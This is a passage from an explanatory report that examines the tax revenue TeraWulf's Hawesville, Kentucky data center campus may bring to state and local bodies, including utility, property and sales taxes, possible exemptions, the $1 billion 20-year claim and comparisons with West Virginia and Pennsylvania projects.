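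In March, TeraWulf held an event to introduce local contractors to Fluor. It told the attorney general that more than 35 companies attended, but wrote in its August timeline that more than 20 local firms did. Both figures could be right if the other companies came from outside the area. The event may have helped local firms win work, but TeraWulf has not disclosed how many contracts they received. TeraWulf also planned to sponsor a table at the county's career fair in October.

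The training could matter more for the permanent jobs than for construction. TeraWulf has about two years from the first college meeting until the campus opens, which is enough time to train technicians. Construction companies usually hire experienced crews and can bring them from other projects. Without a hiring target or published results, residents will find it hard to tell how much the training helped.

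### TeraWulf's tax estimates

The campus will pay several taxes to different public bodies. The first four rows of the table use TeraWulf's August estimates, and the last uses the occupational tax calculated above.

| Tax | Amount per year | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% utility tax on electricity | $7 million | Hancock County Schools |
| Local property taxes | More than $15 million in the first full year | Schools, county, health district and library district |
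| 6% sales tax on electricity | $14 million | State |
| State property and income taxes | No estimate | State |
| 1.6% occupational tax on permanent jobs | $130,000 to $260,000 | County |

School revenue will rise and fall with the price of power. The $7 million estimate implies a power bill of about $233 million, or roughly $61 per MWh if the campus averages 90% of its maximum power. At that level of use, an increase of $10 per MWh would add about $1.1 million a year to the school tax. The schools would have received about $300,000 from the 48 hours of Winter Storm Fern that Big Rivers studied. Revenue would fall if the campus used less electricity or TeraWulf built its own power plant, so the district would be unwise to spend all of it on permanent staff.

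TeraWulf's estimates of $7 million and $14 million come from the same power bill and assume that the campus pays both taxes in full, so the company appears not to expect an exemption from either. Large manufacturers can reduce their sales tax on energy through an authorization similar to the one for the school tax, under rules in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Title 103*. The General Assembly limited the school tax exemption to manufacturing and industrial processing, and it is doubtful that running computers qualifies.

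The property tax estimate of $15 million is harder to explain. TeraWulf expects to spend at least $3.5 billion on the buildings and Anthropic about $10 billion on computers, and the company says local governments can tax both. On $13.5 billion of property, $15 million is a tax rate of about 0.11%, while American homeowners typically pay around 1% of their home's value. Even if the $15 million came from the buildings alone, the rate would be about 0.4%.

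The low estimate may have ordinary explanations. Assessors may value a specialized building at well below its cost, and tax rates for business equipment can differ from those for land. TeraWulf may also have been cautious, since it wrote "more than" $15 million. Another possibility is that the company expected an exemption or a negotiated payment. TeraWulf did not publish the property values or tax rates behind the estimate.

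### Exemptions

It is unclear whether TeraWulf or Anthropic has sought or received tax exemptions for the Hawesville campus. TeraWulf has promised to pay all applicable taxes, but that promise would not cover taxes on exempt property or purchases.

The largest possible exemption is for the computers. At Kentucky's 6% rate, the sales tax on $10 billion of equipment would be $600 million, more than the sales tax TeraWulf expects on 40 years of electricity. TeraWulf's energy plan does not mention a sales tax on the computers. Many states exempt data center equipment to attract investment, so the company may have expected not to owe the tax, but it could also have left the tax out because Anthropic would pay it.

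An industrial revenue bond could reduce the property tax. Typically, a local government issues bonds for a project, takes legal title to the property and leases it back to the company. The property becomes partly or wholly exempt from tax, and the company makes an agreed payment in lieu of taxes, usually smaller than the normal bill. The payment can fund schools and services, but schools may lose money if the agreement gives them less than the tax would have.

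A payment agreement could also protect the county by setting a fixed yearly sum, which would not shrink as the computers aged, and by requiring payment even if the campus stood empty. Whether it would be a good deal for the county depends on the amount and on whether TeraWulf would have built the campus without it. TeraWulf had bought the site and started demolition by August, which would weaken any claim that it needed a tax reduction to come to Hawesville.

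### The claim of $1 billion over 20 years

TeraWulf estimated that the project would generate more than $1 billion in state and local taxes during Anthropic's 20-year lease. It itemized annual taxes of $22 million for local bodies and $14 million for the state. If those amounts stayed constant, the total over the lease would be $720 million, at least $280 million less than the estimate.

The property tax may vary from year to year because computers lose value quickly. Suppose half of the $15 million comes from computers whose taxable value falls by a fifth of the original amount each year, and Anthropic replaces them every five years. They would produce $7.5 million of tax in the first year of each cycle and $1.5 million in the fifth. The 20-year total for all the itemized taxes would fall to $660 million.

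Rising power prices could offset some of that. The next table adds a price increase of 2.5% a year to the same example.

| Assumption | Total over 20 years | Gap to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All itemized taxes stay constant | $720 million | $280 million |
| Computers lose value and are replaced every five years | $660 million | $340 million |
| The same, with power prices rising 2.5% a year | $776 million | $224 million |

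State property and income taxes would have to fill most of the gap, about $11 million to $17 million a year, which is possible. Kentucky taxes corporate income at 5%, so raising $17 million from income tax alone would require $340 million of taxable profit a year. TeraWulf's estimated first-year rent exceeds the likely interest on its bonds by about $320 million, but operating costs and depreciation would reduce its taxable profit. Profits could be much larger later in the lease, when the rent is higher and TeraWulf may have repaid some of its debt.

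The $1 billion is therefore plausible, but much of it depends on the taxes that TeraWulf called more difficult to estimate. The Commission was right to describe the local tax revenue as "not guaranteed". Local bodies would receive less than half of the $1 billion, between $380 million and $440 million over 20 years in the first two rows of the table.

### Who would receive the local money

TeraWulf did not list Hawesville's city government among the recipients. The campus has a Hawesville address but may lie outside the city limits, and if so, the city could not tax the property. The city might still benefit if workers spend money in local shops or move into town. Its residents, like those of Lewisport and the rest of the county, would also benefit from better-funded county services and schools.

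TeraWulf did not say what share of the $15 million in property tax would go to each of the four local bodies. It planned to publish an update on the county's tax revenue in the local newspaper on August 20, but it is unclear whether the update included those shares.

The county government would need about 5% of the $15 million, plus $130,000 of occupational tax from TeraWulf's own staff, to replace the $850,000 it lost from the smelter. If it received 20%, or $3 million, its tax receipts would be almost 50% higher than in the year to June 2025.

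The schools should gain the most, because they alone receive the $7 million utility tax and will also get part of the property tax. Lower state aid could offset some of that gain, since Kentucky generally gives less to school districts with more taxable property. The total expected local revenue of $22 million a year equals more than $2,400 per county resident.

The county will have to manage its share carefully. In March 2026 the Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts reported that the county lacked adequate controls over its receipts, spending and accounting records. The findings concern the risk of errors or misuse and do not establish that anyone took money. But they give some support to the residents who doubted local leaders in the Clarion's survey.

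The county will also have to wait for the full property tax. It normally assesses property on January 1 and mails the bills in November. If Fluor completes the last building in the second quarter of 2028, assessors will first value the finished campus in January 2029, and the county will collect the full tax around the end of that year. It should receive some tax on the unfinished buildings before then. By the end of 2029, the county will have gone without the smelter's payroll revenue for more than seven years, a loss of about $6 million.

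### Evidence from other places

The amount a data center pays local governments varies widely. According to The Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?*, it depends on whether they tax the computers as well as the buildings and whether they grant exemptions. Revenue from a large project in one state is therefore a poor guide to revenue in another unless the tax rules are similar.

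The West Virginia State Treasurer's Office has published estimates for two projects roughly the same size as Hawesville's. *Treasurer Pack Releases Data Center Impact Report* estimates that a $10 billion campus in Berkeley County will bring the county commission $10.5 million a year, and a $7 billion Google project in Putnam County will bring $8.3 million. These figures cover only the county governments, not the schools.

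Schulz, of West Virginia Public Broadcasting, reported that total taxes from the two projects would exceed $100 million a year, or about 0.6% of the planned investment. TeraWulf's itemized taxes for Hawesville come to less than 0.3%. By this comparison, the company's yearly estimates look cautious, and its claim of $1 billion over 20 years looks reasonable. But West Virginia's figures are also forecasts, and state officials will have no large completed data center to assess for years.

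In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, the tax base (the total value of taxable property) grew by $34.2 million, or 6.1%, in one round of assessments. John Fogg Jr., a township supervisor who was still undecided about data centers, linked the increase to a campus that Amazon is building there, according to The Dallas Post's *New construction boosts Luzerne County tax base*. The increase shows that a campus can add taxable property before it is complete. The township's extra income will be much smaller than $34.2 million, because that figure measures property value.

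These examples don't establish how a small county fares after the builders leave. TeraWulf's forecast implies that its workforce in Hancock County will fall from as many as 1,000 to between 95 and 190 in 2028. The county could lose most of its construction payroll tax more than a year before it receives the first property tax on the completed campus. It could reduce the gap by saving some of the construction revenue.
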